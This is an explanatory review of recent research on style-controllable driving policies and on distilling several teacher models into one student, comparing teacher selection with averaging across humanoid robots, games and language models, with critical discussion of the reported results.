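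A recent successor gives the style input a definite meaning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, train a network to assign an aggressiveness value V to each action in its situation. The network learns from pairs of recorded actions, and the probability that the first is the more aggressive one is

e^V₁/(e^V₁ + e^V₂)

If V₁ is 1 higher than V₂, this probability is 73%. A written rule determines which action is more aggressive, so people don't have to compare thousands of pairs. It gives points for speed and throttle and, when another car is within 20 meters, for closeness to that car and for leaving the lane. A separate code captures the other differences between recordings. At run time, the user sets the style with a slider from −1 to 1.

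In 20 random simulated scenarios, STAGE safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance, compared with 51.0% for a cloned policy. A policy with the code but no aggressiveness setting completed 83.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require that setting. Results varied so much between scenarios that the remaining 9 points may be due to chance. The same aggressiveness setting could also make the car accelerate fully from a standstill but turn slowly at a junction, so a driver might have to keep adjusting it.

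Style labels can also reflect the traffic rather than the driver. In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng, Yu and colleagues point out that labels such as "conservative" mean little in a traffic jam, where any driver would be slow. They instead compare six driving programs on the same scenes and learn a style from each, which a user can strengthen, weaken or blend. On a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort, a 60/40 blend of a very assertive style and one close to human driving scored 0.954. Used separately at full strength, the two styles scored 0.941 and 0.903. The human drivers scored 0.948.

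A blend can thus score higher than either of its components, at least on a measure where the weight of each goal is already fixed. But 0.954 was the best result among the settings they tried. For every style, the system also generated 16 possible paths and picked one with a scoring rule based on the benchmark's own, so part of its performance comes from that selection.

A style setting can only produce behavior that the experts showed. If every recorded driver speeds up at yellow lights, no setting will make the learner brake. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot model to recognize styles in labeled demonstrations and then label new ones itself, so people don't have to. Users can still request only styles that occur in the demonstrations.

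## What happens when several teacher models are merged into one student?

A developer with several specialized models often wants to replace them with one, because running them all takes more memory and requires a way to choose which one acts at each moment. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of other models, the teachers. The teachers serve as the experts, and the developer can query them in any state as often as necessary. Many of them give a probability for every possible action instead of a single choice. But when two teachers disagree in the same state, the developer still has to decide what the student should copy.

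### Learning from the student's own outputs

Many recent methods follow DAgger and train the student in situations it has reached by itself. When the student is a language model, it writes a response to a prompt in each round. At every position in the response, a teacher calculates the probability it would give each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns how the teacher would continue after the student's own mistakes. When the student controls a robot, it acts in a simulator, and the teacher supplies an action for every state the student reaches.

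A developer with several teachers can assign a fixed teacher to each task, choose a teacher for each state or token, or average the teachers' outputs. Researchers call the choice of a teacher "routing."

The result of averaging depends on the loss. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal. If the teachers' distributions p₁, p₂, … come first and the student's distribution q second, the weighted sum of the losses is lowest when q = Σ wᵢpᵢ, which is policy mixing. If the student comes first, the sum can be rearranged as

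Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = KL(q‖g) − ln Z, where g = (Πᵢ pᵢ^wᵢ)/Z

and Z makes the probabilities in g add up to 1. The best student then reproduces g, the geometric mean of the teachers.

The two averages can differ a lot. Suppose one teacher gives three tokens the probabilities 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.001, 0.899 and 0.1. Mixing leaves the third token at 10%. The geometric mean raises it to 63%, because each of the other two tokens has a probability near zero under one of the teachers. A student can therefore learn a compromise that neither teacher favors, even when its options are discrete.

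Robot policies usually output a bell curve for each joint. If all the curves have the same width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centers, so a student trained on the average of the teachers' losses learns the mean of their actions. Picking a teacher at random for each training example gives the same expected loss, so a student trained that way should learn nearly the same action.

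### Routing against the mean action

*ComplexMimic* (Pan and Zhao, 2026) compared routing with averaging on a simulated humanoid that imitates recorded human movements in furnished rooms. The recordings are imperfect, and copying one exactly can make the robot run into furniture. A policy that stays close to the recording therefore collides more often, while one with more freedom to avoid obstacles moves less like the person.

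Pan and Zhao trained one teacher for each side of this trade-off. The imitation teacher learned in an empty space, where an attempt ended if the robot strayed even slightly from the recording. The interaction teacher learned in the furnished rooms, with a height map of its surroundings and a looser limit on straying. Pan and Zhao then ran the imitation teacher on every training movement in the furnished rooms. They assigned it the movements it completed and assigned the rest to the interaction teacher.

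In one alternative, the student copied one of the two teachers, chosen at random with equal probability for each movement. In another, it copied the mean of both teachers' actions. The table shows how often the student completed a movement without the average distance between its joints and the recording ever exceeding half a meter. All the students trained on TRUMANS. LINGO has unfamiliar rooms, and GIMO has scans of real rooms.

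| Training | TRUMANS | LINGO | GIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher chosen for each movement | 90.6% | 74.6% | 57.9% |
| Random teacher | 87.4% | 65.4% | 52.0% |
| Mean of both teachers' actions | 87.3% | 63.3% | 53.1% |
| Interaction teacher only | 87.6% | 72.9% | 49.4% |
| Imitation teacher only | 84.7% | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Chosen teacher, no reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 54.1% | 48.3% |

Choosing the teacher worked best on all three datasets. On LINGO, students that learned from the mean action or from random teachers did worse than students with only one teacher. Adding a second teacher can therefore make the student worse if it has to compromise between the two. On GIMO, however, both of these methods beat either teacher alone.

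The random and averaged versions differ by at most about two points, as the argument about expected losses implies. The results are therefore closer to one comparison between selection and averaging than to two.

Pan and Zhao's results have no error bars. LINGO has 8,220 test movements, so chance in the test can't explain an 11-point gap, but another training run might give a different gap. On GIMO's 561 movements, choosing the teacher succeeded on 27 more than using the mean action.

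During distillation, the student also practiced by reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the recording. Removing this practice reduced performance more than replacing the chosen teacher with an average. The full method had the student practice more on movements that it often failed but was still improving on. Without this emphasis, success fell to 87.8%, 67.8% and 51.5% on the three datasets.

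Unlike averaging, routing also used Pan and Zhao's knowledge of which movements the imitation teacher could complete, much as MEGA-DAgger used information about which actions were fast and safe. Pan and Zhao's experiment shows that selection beats averaging when a developer can test the teachers first.

### Do students exceed the specialists they copy?

If a student copies the chosen teacher perfectly, it performs as well as that teacher. It can do better if the whole task requires several teachers, or if it also learns from a reward.

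*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot to get onto and off platforms up to 0.8 meters high, more than the length of its legs. Six teachers each learned one skill: climbing up, climbing down, standing up, lying down, walking or crawling. During distillation, a rule chose a teacher based on the robot's state and the commanded speed, and the student minimized the squared difference between its action and that teacher's. Some practice runs covered one skill and others covered two in a row, so that the student also learned the transitions. The teachers had learned to finish in postures from which the next skill could begin.

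In about 1,000 simulated runs per skill, the student succeeded 98.6% of the time at climbing up, compared with 98.8% for the teacher. The rates were 99.0% and 99.9% for climbing down, 99.1% and 99.5% for standing up, and 100% for both at lying down. Only the difference for climbing down is unlikely to be due to chance. The teachers' success rates were already so close to 100% that the student had almost no room to do better.

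The student also completed 95.4% of 1,000 simulated courses that combined several skills, which no single teacher could have done. It switched by itself from walking to climbing when it reached a platform, but a person still gave the command to stand up or lie down.

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection, with 55,482 recorded movements totaling 176 hours. They first trained a general teacher on all of it, then trained two more on the movements where the general teacher succeeded less than 80% of the time. The dynamic teacher was not penalized for effort or sudden changes, so it could learn jumps and fast turns. The balance teacher began training in weak gravity, which gave it time to learn before it fell.

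They then ran every teacher ten times on each movement and assigned the movement to the teacher with the highest success rate. They used these assignments to train the student with DAgger, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates on the training movements.

| Movements | Dynamic teacher | Balance teacher | Student | Student after reinforcement learning |
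|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.13% | 99.22% | 98.76% | 98.69% |
| Fast and forceful | 98.35% | 97.77% | 97.77% | 97.92% |
| Hard to balance | 93.55% | 92.99% | 94.73% | 92.55% |

Overall, the student did slightly worse than either specialist. One likely reason is that the teachers received exact information from the simulator, while the student received only what the real robot can measure. The student therefore faced the same problem as a learner who can't see behind a parked van but whose expert can.

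On the movements that were hard to balance, the student beat both specialists. A student can do this without outperforming the teacher it copies on any single movement. Suppose one teacher always succeeds at the first of two movements and succeeds 80% of the time at the second, while another teacher does the reverse. Each averages 90%, but a student that copies the better teacher for each movement succeeds every time. This is max-following with one choice per movement, so the fair comparison is with the best teacher for each movement.

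Adding specialist teachers did not always help with new movements. On a difficult set of 227 recordings that the policies had not trained on, a student of the general teacher alone succeeded 94.63% of the time, while the student of all three teachers succeeded 92.95% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the three-teacher student's success rate to 94.89% but lowered its success on the balance movements in the table.

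### How often do language-model teachers disagree?

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement between teachers explains why a student language model loses some of the teachers' abilities. The experiment began with a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming and instruction-following examples. Three copies were then trained further by reinforcement learning, each in one of these subjects, to serve as teachers. The student started from the same original model, and the subject of each prompt determined which teacher it learned from.

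The starting model scored an average of 25.67 on six benchmarks. Using the right teacher for each subject raised the average to 32.35, and training a separate student for each subject raised it to 31.55. A single student taught by all three teachers reached only 28.05, which is 36% of the gain from using the right teacher for each subject. Compared with the separate students, it lost the most in following instructions (6.16 points) and lost 1.89 points in mathematics.

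To measure disagreement, Gao and colleagues computed each of the three teachers' log-probabilities for every token the student generated, then subtracted the lowest from the highest. If the teachers give a token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the difference is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The average difference was 0.126, a ratio of about 1.13 between the highest and lowest probability. Only 0.62% of tokens had a difference above 1. That share was highest for instruction-following, at 3.9%, and was 0.31% for mathematics.

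A small share of disputed tokens can still affect every response. The mathematics and programming responses averaged about 10,500 tokens, so 0.31% is roughly 33 disputed tokens in a typical mathematics response. For instruction-following, 3.9% of 409 tokens is about 16. As in chess, a few decisions could determine the result. The measure also covers only the token that the student wrote, so it misses cases where the teachers assign that token the same probability but favor different alternatives.

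Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether removing the disputed tokens would help. The total score fell by 0.52 points when they left the most disputed 1% of tokens out of the training loss, by 0.73 at 5% and by 0.75 at 20%. They suggest that some of these tokens carry knowledge specific to one subject. A teacher that has learned something the others haven't should assign different probabilities from theirs.

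Replacing the assigned teacher with the average of all three teachers' log-probabilities, only where the difference was at most 1, lowered the score by 0.83 points. This shows that averaging can hurt even where teachers nearly agree, but the experiment didn't test averaging where they clash.

The main problem was response length. Every token counted equally in the loss. Instruction-following tasks made up 20.3% of the prompts but, because their responses were short, only 0.99% of the tokens, so the student learned very little from the instruction-following teacher. In the same way, an expert who supplies most of the recordings at a junction dominates the cloned policy.

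Giving each subject a third of the total weight raised the score by 1.17 points, almost entirely through better instruction-following. Gao and colleagues then gave more weight to subjects in which the student was still far from its teacher, and updated the student's probabilities more often during training. The final student scored 31.24, achieving 83% of the possible gain. It matched the programming teacher at 21.73 but scored below the mathematics teacher (22.42 against 24.24) and the instruction-following teacher (49.58 against 51.08).

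### Choosing a teacher for every token

*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that selection helped in another language-model experiment. The teachers were seven copies of the student, each given the final answer to the mathematics problem and some or all of a solution. One copy received the whole solution, and the other six received half or three quarters of it, taken from the beginning, the end or a random place.

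Their method chooses one of the seven teachers for each token in the student's response:

1. Each teacher votes for the token if it gives the token a higher probability than the student did, and against it otherwise.
2. The method keeps only the teachers on the majority side.
3. From these, it picks the teacher whose probabilities for all possible next tokens differ most from the student's.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.4, and the teachers give it 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.1. Four teachers give it a higher probability than the student does and three give it a lower one, so the vote is to raise the probability. The last teacher is therefore excluded, even though it disagrees with the student most strongly. The vote decides whether the student should become more or less likely to write the token, and the last step favors a strong correction in that direction.

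Luo and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of using the same seven teachers. The table gives average scores on three mathematics competitions for a student with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Random teacher for each token | 53.6 |
| Average of all teachers' losses | 53.7 |
| Best single teacher | 56.2 |
| Vote, then a random teacher from the majority | 56.6 |
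| Vote, then the teacher farthest from the student | 57.0 |
| Farthest teacher without a vote | 52.9 |

As on the humanoid, the random choice and the average gave almost the same result, and both did worse than the best single teacher. Nearly all the improvement came from the vote. Without it, choosing the farthest teacher was worse than choosing at random, probably because the farthest teacher is sometimes wrong.

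The lead over the best single teacher is small, at 0.8 points. Two of the competitions have 30 problems each, and solving one more of them every time would raise the average by 1.1 points. The researchers also tested each student at several stages of training and reported its best result on the test problems. The gap of 3.3 points between selection and averaging is more convincing, but they compared the two methods only on the smallest of their three models.

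They also tried to show that the best teacher changes within a response. A teacher took over at some point in the student's response, wrote up to 256 tokens and handed control back to the student, which finished the answer. The teacher that helped most at one point also helped most at another only about half the time. But each teacher had only four completed answers at each point, so luck must account for some of these changes. A teacher that leads to three correct answers out of four may be no better than one that leads to two.

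### Teachers from different games

Some teachers conflict because they learned in different environments. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a model to play browser games from screenshots and tested it on games it had never played. NS-Shaft and Cubefield can look alike but require opposite actions. The player steers toward platforms to land on them in NS-Shaft and away from blocks in Cubefield.

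The original teachers were programs that read the internal data of their own game, so none of them could play another game. To compare them, Yi and colleagues trained a specialist whose only input was screenshots for each game. They then calculated each specialist's average cross-entropy loss on the correct actions in recordings from all the training games. A specialist with a low average loss fits its own game well and conflicts little with the others.

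The method converts these losses into weights for the teachers. It subtracts the mean loss from each teacher's loss and divides by the standard deviation, so that better teachers get lower values z. Each teacher's share is then

0.9 · e⁻ᶻ/Σe⁻ᶻ + 0.1/M

for M teachers, and its weight is M times its share. For the jumping game Boxel Rebound and the block-stacking game Stack, the average losses were 0.383 and 0.637. The values of z are −1 and 1, which gives weights of 1.69 and 0.31. With only two teachers, z is always −1 and 1, so the weights would be the same if the losses were 0.50 and 0.51.

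These weights apply only to corrections that the teachers gave while the student was playing. The much larger set of recordings from the teachers' own play keeps its original weight. The table shows how many of 30 attempts reached the first target in each new game. GeoDash requires well-timed jumps, and Doodle Jump requires steering toward platforms.

| Training | GeoDash | Doodle Jump |
|---|---|---|
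| Best single-game specialist | 14 | 6 |
| Teachers' recordings only | 11 | 2 |
| Recordings and equally weighted corrections | 7 | 8 |
| Recordings and corrections weighted by conflict | 26 | 24 |

With equal weights, corrections from Stack made the student worse at GeoDash. Lowering their weight more than reversed the decline. The final student did much better in the new games than any specialist. But the specialists had learned only from recordings, while the student had also learned from corrections to its own play, so the comparison doesn't show how much it gained from having several teachers.

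A simple control also makes the GeoDash result less impressive. A program that jumped in a fixed rhythm, without using any screen input, reached the target 16 times, more often than the best specialist. The equivalent program never reached the target in Doodle Jump. The Doodle Jump training data contained only 107 corrections alongside 2,104 recordings, so the tripling of the success rate from reweighting them is surprising. The 30 attempts show how much results vary by chance within the game, but not how much they would change if the model were trained again.

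This method adjusts how much the student learns from each teacher as a whole. It doesn't select an action in each state, so it can't use a teacher that is right about timing but wrong about direction. Yi and colleagues mention state-dependent weights as future work.

### When fixed weights are enough

*X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) averages teachers from different model families, which divide text into tokens differently. For example, the number 201 is one token in Llama models and three in Qwen models, so the teachers' probabilities can't be compared directly. X-Token uses a table that links each student token to up to four of a teacher's tokens. The student learns from existing text instead of its own responses, and its loss is a weighted sum of the losses for each teacher.

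The researchers compared fixed weights with weights that favored more confident teachers. They measured confidence by how well a teacher predicted the actual text, by the entropy of its predictions, or by the probability of its top prediction. The table gives the average scores on five benchmarks. The smaller student learned from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and the larger one from Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B.

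| Weights | Student with 1 billion parameters | Student with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40.29 | 51.48 |
| 80% for Phi | 40.48 | 52.19 |
| By prediction of the text | 40.21 | 51.33 |
| By entropy | 39.81 | 51.59 |
| By highest probability | 40.16 | 51.30 |

Fixed weights worked best, but the researchers had to try several ratios to find the best one. With the smaller student, giving Llama 80% of the weight lowered the score to 38.76. Equal weights needed no search and did about as well as the more complicated schemes. Studies of human judgment have similarly found that a plain average often does better than one weighted by poor estimates of skill.

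The choice of teachers mattered more than the weighting scheme. The smaller student scored 39.18 with Phi alone and 38.85 with Qwen alone, but only 38.49 with both. Replacing Qwen with Llama raised the score to 40.48, although Llama was by far the weakest teacher, scoring 46.93 against Qwen's 66.42. Sreenivas and colleagues explain that Phi and Qwen are both strong in mathematics and reasoning, while Llama adds common-sense knowledge. But Llama also divides text the same way as the student, so its probabilities can be used without conversion, and the experiment doesn't separate these two advantages.

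### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether the student can tell which teacher's behavior applies. A mathematics problem looks different from a request to write a polite letter, so one model can learn to treat them differently even if the teachers would disagree. Gao and colleagues tested their student on the subjects it had learned. In a new game, no teacher matches the task exactly, so the student has to rely on habits from games that look similar, and conflicts between those habits are much more likely to cause mistakes.

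Teachers that come from the same model tend to agree because they share most of their knowledge, but they can still conflict. In *Open-MOPD*, the three teachers were so similar that adding their parameter changes to the original model, without distillation, produced a model that scored 30.46, well above the first distilled student. Similar merging worked badly in Doodle Jump, where the specialists also came from one model but had learned opposite ways of steering. Five of the six merged models never reached the target, and the sixth reached it twice. Luo and colleagues' teachers were copies of the student, and choosing between them still helped.

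The type of output also matters. The mean of two joint angles can be a movement that neither teacher would make. With tokens, policy mixing at least produces output to which one of the teachers gives a high probability, and a low temperature can then turn the mixture into a vote. This may be why averaging was useful in *X-Token*, whose loss puts the teacher's distribution first. Luo and colleagues' formula puts the student's distribution first, which makes the average a geometric mean and can favor a compromise. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of average or tests the same method on both robots and text.

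Of the seven studies, only those by Pan and Zhao and by Luo and colleagues compare selection with averaging while keeping the teachers and the rest of the training the same. Selection did better in both, but it could be based on knowledge of what works, because the humanoid's teachers had already attempted every movement and the mathematics teachers had seen the answer. These results don't show that a student should select when nobody knows which teacher is right.
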